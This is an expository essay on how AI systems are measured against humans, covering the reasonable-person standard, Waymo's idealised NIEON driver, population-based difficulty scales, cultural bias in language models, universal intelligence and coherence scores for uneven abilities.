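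Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for assuming that a failure always means an ability is missing, when something unrelated may have caused it. Even the way researchers test a model can cause a failure. They can ask it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or they can check which sentence it assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar. Too little computation can also hide an ability. Some models fail a problem when they must answer immediately but solve it when they can work through more steps.

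The danger is that someone can always find an excuse for a failure. Kahneman joked that defenders of human reason had a kit of excuses, including temporary insanity and a difficult childhood, and defenders of machines could assemble their own. For example, language models have matched people on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The models did worse when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had run the original tests, replied that the shuffled version requires counting letters, which the models did badly. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the result. But a test of general reasoning should perhaps include analogies in unfamiliar alphabets.

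A fair rule is to accept an excuse for an error only if the error goes away when researchers remove the supposed obstacle. The native speaker who wrote "is" should be able to correct it on a second look, and a model should be able to correct its error with more time or a few examples. If counting was the obstacle in the letter puzzles, a model with a counting tool should do about as well with the shuffled alphabet as with the normal one. The rule applies equally to the students Stanovich and West tested. Some of them made similar mistakes on different puzzles, which weakens the case that they merely slipped.

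### Are machine errors different in kind?

Defenders of the double standard reply that machines don't make the same mistakes as people. A person who writes "is" instead of "are" is still a competent speaker. But Firestone mentions a champion quiz system that placed Toronto in America, systems that solved college-level mathematics but couldn't add a string of ones, and another that mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Someone who made these mistakes would seem not to understand the subject at all, so perhaps the machine's correct answers don't come from understanding either.

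This reply is sometimes right, but a strange answer can have a reasonable explanation. Buckner argues that the pattern labelled "crossword puzzle" does look like a crossword puzzle, just as an inkblot can look like a duck, but the network had no way to indicate that the pattern only resembled one. He also cites experiments in which networks trained only on images altered to fool a classifier did well on ordinary images. They were apparently using real patterns that people don't notice.

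An unusual method isn't necessarily a bad one, either. Millière and Rathkopf call it *mechanistic chauvinism* to assume that a machine lacks an ability because it doesn't do the task in the human way. A machine with a general method of addition can add, even if no person uses that method, whereas one that has memorised a huge table of sums can't, because it will fail on any sum outside the table. By this test, failing to add a string of ones counts against a system because it shows that the system's method doesn't work in general, not because the error is strange.

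The strangeness of machine errors matters in practice. Hospitals and banks know what mistakes tired employees make and have procedures to catch them. A mistake that no person would make can get past those procedures, and thousands of copies of a system may all make it at once. This is a strong reason to demand more testing before anyone relies on a machine, but it doesn't justify calling a grammatical error a slip when a person makes it and ignorance when a model makes the same one.

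Another objection is that humans are the only suitable standard because they are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin with a comparison to humans. But they treat human abilities as a guide to what to look for, so a machine might still have the same ability in a different form.

### Model humans in law

Courts have long used imaginary people as standards. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man's haystack caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had used his own best judgement, but the court held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence. The law of negligence still compares people's conduct with what a *reasonable person* would have done. The reasonable person is close to the idea of a person without lapses, because he or she is never careless, as every real person sometimes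 is.

English negligence law doesn't excuse a driver's lack of skill. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced one after a crash that broke her instructor's knee. She was liable even though she was doing her best, because the court judged her performance rather than her effort.

Patent law idealises a person's knowledge. An inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a *person of ordinary skill* in the field. Courts assume that this person is familiar with all the relevant published work, which no real engineer is, but has only ordinary creativity. If this person were as inventive as the best engineers, far fewer inventions would qualify for a patent.

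A judge or jury decides what either imaginary person would have done in one particular case, often after hearing from experts who disagree. An AI benchmark requires thousands of questions to be settled in advance, with a score for each.

### Model drivers

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses an idealised human as a benchmark. It requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. But the Act doesn't state how many crashes a careful and competent driver would have.

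The American robotaxi company Waymo has built a computer model of an idealised driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". This driver is never drunk or drowsy and always looks at the danger, but still needs time to react. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo's researchers set the model's reaction times by fitting a statistical distribution to the response times of real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began.

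The simulated driver then brakes or steers. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes the braking as a deceleration that increases at a constant rate up to a maximum, and calls the model pioneering because it also includes steering out of the way.

Even after Waymo has removed impairment and distraction from its benchmark, someone still has to decide how quickly the benchmark driver reacts. Small differences matter a lot. At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts half a second later travels about another 7 metres before starting to brake. Waymo can make the standard stricter or more lenient by shifting the response times, which *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* compares to choosing a different percentile of human drivers.

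In the tests, another road user causes a dangerous situation, and Waymo's system has to do well enough compared with NIEON at avoiding collisions, and injuries in particular. In 2022, Waymo published results from simulations of real fatal crashes. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's system avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

For every eight crashes, Waymo's system avoided one more than the idealised driver did. Waymo built both the system and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The percentages can't be compared with real drivers' success rate in dangerous situations, because the researchers started from crashes that real drivers had failed to avoid.

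NIEON also represents only part of what makes a driver careful and competent. A careful driver slows down near a school before any child steps into the road, and so avoids many conflicts. These tests don't measure how often Waymo's system would cause a conflict, because another road user always causes it.

### Why general intelligence is harder to idealise

Researchers can build a model like NIEON because nearly everyone agrees that a collision is a failure, and because they can measure how drivers react. The idealisation is also modest, since many real drivers are sober and watching the road at any given moment. Waymo could therefore observe people in the condition it wanted to model.

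Nobody has observed a perfectly rational person or one with unlimited knowledge. Researchers could calculate the right answer to a probability puzzle and treat it as the answer such a person would give, but then the human plays no part in the benchmark. A task such as advising a couple on whether to separate may have no agreed right answer to calculate.

Even a person without lapses is hard to model across many tasks. In the exam example, the woman loses separate marks to slips, bad reasoning and lack of time. In practice, more time would also help her catch slips, and someone with a better grasp of statistics would need less time. So researchers could not work out her idealised score by adding back the marks lost to one kind of error.

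The approach used for NIEON might still work for other narrow tasks. A hospital could measure how accurately radiologists read scans in the first hour of a shift, without interruptions, and use the result as the standard for a rested and attentive radiologist. To cover general intelligence, researchers would need a standard like this for every kind of task, and combining them would produce a composite human as well as an idealised one.

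## The whole population as the scale, or no human benchmark at all

Anyone who compares an AI system with an accountant or a careful driver has to justify that choice. Some researchers avoid the choice by comparing the system with the whole population and reporting how many people can do what it does. Others leave humans out and define machine intelligence by a set of tasks, a formula or its effects on the world.

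### A scale for the world population

The Google DeepMind framework takes its percentiles from a sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, by Peter Romero and colleagues, aims for a scale based on all of humanity. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's people, so the researchers use the results of people who have taken tests to estimate how everyone would do.

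The study starts with questions that many people have already answered and keeps only those that need no pictures. Its five sources include PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds; TIMSS, which tests schoolchildren in mathematics and science; and ICAR, a free set of reasoning puzzles.

A language model then follows written rubrics to rate how much each question requires of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, attention and natural science. It rates each one from 0 to 5 or more. A question might require a lot of arithmetic and hardly any understanding of other people.

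Next, the researchers ask language models how the world's population would do. One PISA question has students calculate a man's walking speed, using a formula that relates the length of his pace to his steps per minute. Only 19% of the students got it right. The researchers give the model the question, this figure and a description of the students, and ask what percentage of all people would succeed under similar exam conditions. The model has to allow for differences in age, health and schooling, and for how much people forget after they leave school.

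Finally, the researchers turn each estimate into a level of difficulty:

$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

Here *p* is the share of the world population that would answer correctly, and *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can answer is at level 1, and one that a hundredth can answer is at level 2. Each level is passed by a tenth as many people as the level below. If the models estimated that 8% of people could work out the walking speed, the question would be at level 1.1. (Part of the paper uses a variant of the formula that adds half a level to every question.)

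A logarithmic scale shows differences between rare abilities better than percentiles do. The 99th and 99.99th percentiles look almost the same, but in a world of 8 billion people, 80 million are at or above the 99th and only 800,000 are at or above the 99.99th. On the base-10 scale, these percentiles are levels 2 and 4.

### How good the estimates are

Romero and colleagues could not check their estimates for the whole world, so they tested an easier version of the task. They gave the models the results of one group, such as the women or the people from one country, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who had taken the test.

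On the ICAR puzzles, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. Assuming that everyone did as well as the smaller group gave an error of about 7 points, so the models' adjustments helped. On TIMSS, the more varied test, the adjustments helped little or not at all. The average error was 12 to 16 points, while the smaller group's unadjusted results were off by about 13 points and gave a better ranking of the questions by difficulty than any of the models did.

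The TIMSS errors also followed a pattern. The correlation between estimated and actual results was about 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but only about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue from this that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows. This is a problem for a scale that is supposed to represent everyone, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

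Estimating results for the whole world also requires a much larger extrapolation than the one the researchers tested. About three quarters of the people in the original ICAR sample were in the United States, and most were students. Their scores are weak evidence of how a 60-year-old farmer in Ethiopia would do.

The researchers also found that a base of 10 did not suit every ability. The table shows some of the bases they calculated and how many people would pass the next level for every 100 who pass a given one.

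| What the question demands | Base | People who pass the next level, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | 3 |
| Attention | 17 | 6 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 15 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 20 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 57 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 79 |

On the original rubrics, level 4 in attention is far rarer than level 4 in spatial reasoning, so a system that reached both would be more impressive in attention. Romero and colleagues report that, after they adjusted the bases, current AI systems compare better with humans in knowledge than in other abilities. The bases are rough, though, because some abilities had few hard questions. For social reasoning, the fitted line sloped the wrong way, as if people found the harder questions easier.

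The method uses human results to build a scale and then measures humans on it, which may seem circular. Romero and colleagues answer that someone could define a unit of length as the average human foot and use it to measure anything, including feet. They are right, but defining that unit would involve measuring real feet. Here, language models estimate many of the human results that researchers will later use to judge language models. If the models overestimate how many adults can do long division, a machine that can do it will look less impressive than it is.

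Using everyone as the reference group is still a choice. Romero and colleagues point out that "everyone" includes babies and people whose minds have declined with age, so the human level may be easier to reach than with a sample of healthy, educated adults. Large countries such as India and China can also dominate the group. The researchers compare their scale to the metre, whose exact length matters little as long as everyone uses the same one. Anyone can then place 15-year-old students or physicists on the scale next to an AI system. But no level on it marks the start of AGI, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is AGI still has to choose a threshold.

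### Whose answers language models resemble

The estimates for the whole world depend on how well language models know people outside rich Western countries. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that they know them well. The researchers compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations to the World Values Survey, which asks adults about subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics. They collected 1,000 answers from GPT to each question, to get a spread of opinion like a country's, and compared 262 variables.

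GPT's answers differed in some ways from those of every nation. They were closest to the answers from the United States and Uruguay, then a group including Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany, and furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the greater the distance, the less GPT's answers resembled that nation's, with a correlation of −0.70.

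Psychologists call societies like the United States WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Atari and colleagues think GPT resembles people in these societies because those people wrote most of the text it learned from.

The researchers found the same bias in GPT on a grouping task. When asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" belong together, people in WEIRD societies are more likely to choose hair and beard, because they are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere are more likely to choose hair and shampoo, because shampoo goes on hair. Neither answer is wrong. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

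The most worrying result for a population scale is that GPT's average person resembles someone from a WEIRD society, though most people don't live in one. When the researchers asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete a sentence beginning "I am", it answered as people in WEIRD societies tend to, with personal characteristics such as being hard-working. People elsewhere more often mention their family and social roles.

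These results concern values and habits of thought rather than ability, so they are relevant to whether a model is human-like but not to whether it is human-level. They date from 2023, and newer models may differ, although Romero and colleagues used more recent models, including GPT-5, and still got their best TIMSS results mainly in Western and English-speaking countries. Atari has since advised people in industry to "be allergic to the term human", according to IT Brief Australia.

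### Are humans general?

Some people think humans are the wrong standard for generality, however representative the sample. *The Relativity of AGI*, by Angshul Majumdar, objects that "human-level" is undefined and also argues that humans aren't general, because their abilities suit the narrow range of tasks that their surroundings and culture have prepared them for. For example, they routinely fail at arithmetic with very large numbers, which is trivial for a machine.

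Majumdar would call a system an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, the frequency of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget for resources such as time and computing power. The system must then meet nine conditions, which include learning new tasks and judging its own chances of success accurately. The condition for breadth is:

$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

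In this formula, *τ* is a task drawn at random from the mix of tasks *μ*, *Π(τ)* is the system's score on it, *θ* is the pass mark, and *δ* is the share of tasks the system may fail. If *θ* is 70 and *δ* is 0.05, the system must score at least 70 on at least 95% of the tasks.

The mix of tasks can decide whether a system meets the condition. Suppose a system passes every task, and someone then changes the mix so that 6% of the tasks involve tying shoelaces, which it can't do. The same system no longer meets the condition. Majumdar claims that even arbitrarily small changes can have this effect, but his proof covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate. Replacing 1% of the tasks couldn't disqualify this system, though it could disqualify one that already failed 4.5% of them.

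Majumdar's definition doesn't mention humans, but it is hard to apply without using them as a benchmark. Someone has to choose the tasks and the pass mark, and the obvious choices are the tasks people do and the scores they get.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, also thinks human intelligence is specialised. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) ask whether Magnus Carlsen is any good at chess. Many people consider him the greatest player of all time, but the best programs are far better, and writing one that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good only by human standards, and that humans are bad at chess. People feel that their intelligence is general because they can't see their blind spots. Evolution made them good at what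 survival required, such as moving around and recognising what they see.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything a computer could compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

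Their reply shows that humans aren't universal, but "general" usually means something weaker. A general store doesn't sell everything, and a person can have general intelligence, compared with a chess program, without being able to learn every possible task. Most definitions of AGI require no more than this. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing about a word, and answer that the word matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because researchers who aim to copy human abilities may neglect useful tasks that no human can do.

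Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure its intelligence by how fast it learns. But the definition still needs a reference human, because exceeding humans at chess could mean beating an average player or beating Magnus Carlsen. They also leave open which tasks count as useful.

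### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg now defines minimal AGI by what people can typically do, but he once helped devise a measure with no people in it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, observe that an IQ score only compares a person with a group. This would work badly for machines, because some could be many orders of magnitude better than others and the group would change with every advance in technology. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure. They based it on the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

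$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The universal intelligence, *Υ*, of an agent *π* is the weighted sum of the rewards it can expect across *E*, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. An environment can be anything that gives the agent observations and rewards, from a game of guessing coin flips to a model of a city. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K(μ)* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

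Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others would score 0.100. An agent that earned 0.4 in the simplest and a perfect 1 in both others would score 0.082.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that some environments have to count more than others because there are infinitely many of them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that this weighting makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about as much information as a dozen typed characters. Any realistic workplace would surely take far more to describe, so doing well there would add almost nothing to the score.

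The measure also depends on the programming language researchers use to write the environments. In a language with a one-symbol command for chess, chess would be a very simple environment and so carry a lot of weight. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the right choice of language can make almost the whole score depend on any single environment. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a human, but someone still has to choose the language, and that choice can matter just as much.

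Nobody can calculate the score exactly, either. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that *K* is incomputable, meaning no program can work it out for every environment. The agent with the highest score is AIXI, a theoretical design by Hutter. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the measure is only a theoretical definition and isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

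Goldfeder and colleagues reject universal intelligence as a goal because no system with finite resources could do well in every environment. This objection is weaker against using it as a scale, since a thermometer can have markings that the weather never reaches. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, like that the measure doesn't require likeness to humans, but note that it leaves out the limited resources and the institutions that a system would have to work with in the real world.

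### Defining AI by its effects

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a more practical definition in 2021. He was interested in AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and thought something narrower than AGI might be enough. His example was PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), which is AI, in one system or several, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

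PASTA doesn't have to match any particular scientist. It might have worse ideas than a good chemist but test a thousand times as many. A microscope wouldn't count as PASTA, even though it speeds up research, because people still have to do the rest of the work.

Effects are a difficult measure because they depend on more than the AI. If new drugs have to go through years of clinical trials, an AI system could transform software long before it transformed medicine. A badly chosen effect may also have little to do with intelligence. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, a sum that a narrow but very popular product could earn.

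### Questions that need a human comparison

A hospital deciding whether to let an AI system read its scans needs to know whether the system misses more tumours than its radiologists do. It can't learn that from a universal intelligence score or from evidence that AI is speeding up physics. Romero and colleagues call comparison with humans "critical" for working out when AI can automate people's tasks and for explaining its risks to the public, who have some intuition about what humans can and can't do.

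A human comparison can enter a definition even when the wording doesn't mention one. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI. In his test, as Fletcher and Vu Khan describe it, an AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing it is an AI. Transformative AI arrives when agents can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Mann doesn't specify a reference human, but the employer supplies one by comparing the agent with the people who could do the job instead.

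Some tasks don't need a human comparison. A meteorologist can check a forecasting system against the next day's weather, regardless of how well a person would have done without a computer. But if the question is whether to trust a machine to replace someone, the relevant humans are the ones who do the work now.

For the hospital, the relevant humans are its radiologists, not the world population. Suppose one person in 20,000 is a radiologist and nobody else can read scans. A scan that half of all radiologists read correctly would be at level 4.6 on the base-10 scale. A system that only reached level 4 would do better than 99.99% of humanity and still get that scan wrong.

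## Can one person be average, or excellent, at everything?

Many standards for AGI require a system to reach a set level in every ability, such as the human median in each of ten mental faculties or a top expert's level in virtually every task. People are usually better at some things than at others, so very few would meet such a standard, even though it sounds like a description of an ordinary or outstanding person.

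### The average man

The idea of a person who is average in every way goes back to Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century Belgian astronomer and statistician. Today in Science History quotes his claim that the average man is "in a nation what the centre of gravity is in a body".

*Adolphe Quetelet as Statistician* (Hankins, 1908) explains how Quetelet came to see the average man as more than a calculation. The heights of 100,000 French conscripts were spread around their mean just as the errors might be if a clumsy person with crude instruments had measured one man of average height again and again. Quetelet concluded that everything happens as if there were a single type of man, from whom real men differ by accident. He later extended the idea to intellectual and moral qualities.

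One objection is that separate averages may not fit together in one person. The same problem arises with right-angled triangles. If one has sides of 3, 4 and 5 and another has sides of 5, 12 and 13, the average sides are 4, 8 and 9. A triangle with those sides isn't right-angled, because its longest side would need to be about 8.94.

In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant in the US Air Force, looked for the average man among 4,063 of the Air Force's flying personnel. He used ten measurements that matter for clothing, such as height, sleeve length and neck circumference. Daniels counted a man as average on a measurement if the man was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which usually covered the middle 25 to 30% of the men. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread.) For height, the range was 174 to 178 cm.

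Daniels then went through the measurements one at a time, removing every man outside the average range. After height, 1,055 men remained. Chest circumference reduced that to 302, and sleeve length to 143. After nine measurements two men remained, and neither was average on the tenth.

Body measurements are correlated. Tall men, for example, tend to have long arms. As a result, 28 men passed the first five measurements, whereas about 6 would have if the measurements had been independent. But the correlations were too weak for anyone to pass all ten.

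Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the exercise with newer data and a slightly wider range. Three of 6,068 people in the US military were average on all ten measurements, and none of 2,391 civilians were.

Daniels removed men for being too tall as well as too short. This is the right method for a standard of likeness, because a machine with a far better memory than average would not resemble a typical person. A standard of attainment is easier to meet, because a machine can't fail it by doing too well.

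### The arithmetic for ten abilities

Suppose a test covers ten abilities. If they were independent, so that someone's memory score didn't help predict their arithmetic score, the share of people at or above the median in all ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The share in the top tenth in all ten would be 1 in 10 billion, and there are fewer than 10 billion people on Earth.

Real abilities tend to go together. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the share at or above the median in all ten is 1 in 11, and the proof is short. Give each person eleven random draws from the same distribution. Ten of them, *Z*₁ to *Z*₁₀, belong to one ability each. The eleventh, *Z*₀, is a shared handicap, such as poor schooling, that lowers every ability equally:

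$$A_i = Z_i - Z_0$$

Any two abilities share *Z*₀, which accounts for half the variation in each, so their correlation is 0.5. The median of each ability is 0, because *Zᵢ* is as likely to be above *Z*₀ as below it. A person is therefore at or above the median in all ten abilities only when *Z*₀ is the smallest of the eleven draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/11. For *n* abilities it is 1/(*n* + 1), so only about one person in a thousand would reach the median in all of a thousand abilities.

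There is no such shortcut for the top tenth. If the draws follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the share of people in the top tenth in all ten abilities is:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z)\,\Phi(z-1.81)^{10}\,dz \approx 0.0016$$

Here *z* is the shared draw with its sign reversed, *φ* is the height of the bell curve at *z*, and *Φ* is the share of the curve below a given point. For each *z*, the formula takes the chance that one ability reaches the top tenth and raises it to the tenth power to cover all ten abilities. Averaging over every *z* gives about 1 person in 620.

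### How closely human abilities go together

Psychologists have found for more than a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single *general factor* typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests. This factor is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Some psychologists think it reflects one underlying capacity, such as mental speed, while others think the tests merely draw on overlapping skills.

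If ten tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the general factor's share of the variation is (1 + 9*r*)/10. A share of 40 to 60% implies correlations of about 0.33 to 0.56. The table shows how many people would reach each standard, assuming normal distributions.

| Correlation between each pair | At or above the median in all ten | In the top tenth in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10 billion |
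| 0.33 | 1 in 23 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 620 |
| 0.56 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 370 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |

Assuming equal correlations is a simplification, and real ones can be lower. The correlations between Stanovich and West's reasoning tasks, for example, were only 0.25 to 0.40, and skills that people learn separately, such as welding and translation, may be even less closely related.

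"Average at every task" therefore excludes about nine people in ten, even on the more generous estimates. It describes a composite human built from different people's middle scores. If the correlations are 0.5, the pass mark for each ability would have to be at about the 14th percentile for half of all people to pass all ten.

"Excellent at every task" also describes a composite human, and a much rarer one. If the correlations between the ten abilities were 0.5, about 1 person in 100,000 would be at the 99th percentile in all of them. Time as well as talent limits how many professional skills one person can learn. If each of the 44 occupations in OpenAI's GDPval test took five years to learn, one person would need 220 years to learn them all.

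A composite standard can still be useful. A company that wants to know whether an AI system could replace its entire staff should compare the system with the entire staff. But a system that falls below the median in one of ten abilities isn't necessarily less generally intelligent than an ordinary person, because most ordinary people would also fall below the median in at least one of them.

### How to combine uneven scores

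If a standard sets a pass mark for every ability, one result below the mark is enough to fail. Strong results can hide a weak one when the scores are averaged instead. For example, a system that can't store memories could still score 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. It uses *generalised means*, a family of averages that includes the ordinary one. For scores *s*₁ to *sₙ*, the generalised mean is:

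$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean (multiply the *n* scores together and take the *n*th root), and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

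Fourati calculates the mean for every *p* from 1 to −1 and averages the results to get one coherence score. In the table, an even system scores 60 in each of three abilities, while an uneven one scores 90, 80 and 10. The last two columns show Fourati's published results for two OpenAI models, which are based on Hendrycks and colleagues' domain scores.

| Way of combining the scores | Even system | Uneven system | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
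|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 60 | 60 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 60 | 42 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 60 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 60 | 42 | 7 | 24 |

(GPT-5's 58 is one point above the total of the domain scores given earlier.)

GPT-5 loses more than half its score because of its zero for storing new memories. Fourati also recalculated the means with that zero raised to 30 and the other nine scores unchanged. The arithmetic mean rises by only 3 points, while the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. A developer who wanted a higher coherence score would therefore work on memory first, whereas a point gained in any domain raises the arithmetic mean equally.

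However, GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends partly on an arbitrary choice about how to handle zeros. A single score of zero would make the mean 0, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. Using a thousandth instead would raise the mean to about 31. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice, but it would still range from about 22 if the zeros were kept to about 29 if they were replaced with a thousandth.

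Fourati argues that a score of 24 is more realistic than 58 because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, and GPT-5's results on easier puzzles would have been close to a different score.

The result also depends on how finely the test divides abilities. GPT-5 scores 60% in auditory processing because it transcribes speech perfectly but gets nothing for rhythm or musical judgement. When Fourati combines these smaller skills with a geometric mean, the 60% falls to nearly zero. By the same method, a person who hears speech perfectly but has no sense of rhythm would also score almost zero in auditory processing.

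Disability is a more serious problem for the measure. Suppose a deaf woman gets full marks in nine domains and zero in auditory processing. Her arithmetic mean is 90, but her coherence score is about 38. Nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Fourati holds that a system that fails completely in perception or long-term memory can't be general, whatever its average. That seems right for some failures, such as being unable to learn anything new, but the formula penalizes a zero in any domain equally.

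### Is there a general factor in AI systems?

If AI systems had a strong general factor, one overall score would be a good guide to how they compare across many tasks. Krakauer looked for one by treating language models like people taking a set of mental tests. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half the scores are missing. The main analysis uses five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, and the 19 models with scores on all five.

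Krakauer found that one factor explained 90% of the variation in models' scores, far more than the 40 to 60% usual in people. But newer models tend to be better at everything, which inflates the figure. The same would happen if psychologists tested children aged 5 to 15 together, because the older ones would do better on every test. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still explained 77%. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found about 66% in 591 models.

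The "fall" in the title comes from comparing models released at about the same time. On four of the benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones, though there were only four later models, too few for a statistical test. Krakauer attributes the decline to companies building different kinds of model, including some that spend longer reasoning before they answer. Benchmarks also became too easy over this period, and when most models score near the top of a test, the small differences between them don't reliably predict their other scores.

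Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, and that models with better knowledge tend to be worse at programming than their overall level would predict. Krakauer's evidence is that most correlations between benchmarks turn negative once the general factor is removed. But removing it makes negative correlations almost unavoidable. If five tests count about equally towards the factor, what remains of a model's scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its overall level on one test has to be below it on others. The remaining correlations should then average about −0.25 even without any real trade-off, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

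Even a very strong general factor wouldn't show that an AI system is equally good at everything, because the factor describes how models differ from one another. If every model scored zero on storing new memories and the models kept the same order on every other test, the general factor would explain all the variation, since a test on which every model scores zero adds none. Yet every model would have the same enormous gap. None of the five benchmarks tests sight, hearing or memory from one day to the next, so Krakauer's results are compatible with GPT-5's zero.

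### Compensating for weaknesses

People manage well with uneven abilities because they find ways around their weaknesses. Someone with a poor memory keeps a diary, and someone who is bad at arithmetic uses a calculator. Krakauer thinks machines should be allowed such aids too, and compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, think such workarounds make a system look more general than it is.

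Fourati argues against compensation because some abilities depend on others. In people, for example, limits on working memory and mental speed can hold back reasoning and learning. Someone with severe amnesia could use a diary to remember appointments, but not to become a surgeon. They would have to read thousands of pages every morning to recover what their colleagues already knew, and reading about stitches wouldn't give them the skill that comes from practice.

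Researchers can test how much a tool helps. They could give a system a file for its notes, assign it a month of work in an unfamiliar office and compare it with a new employee. If the system did as well by the end, at a similar speed, its lack of built-in memory wouldn't matter for that job. The result might be different for another job, just as good reading can make up for deafness in most office work but not in tuning pianos. So no single value of *p* can be right for all jobs.

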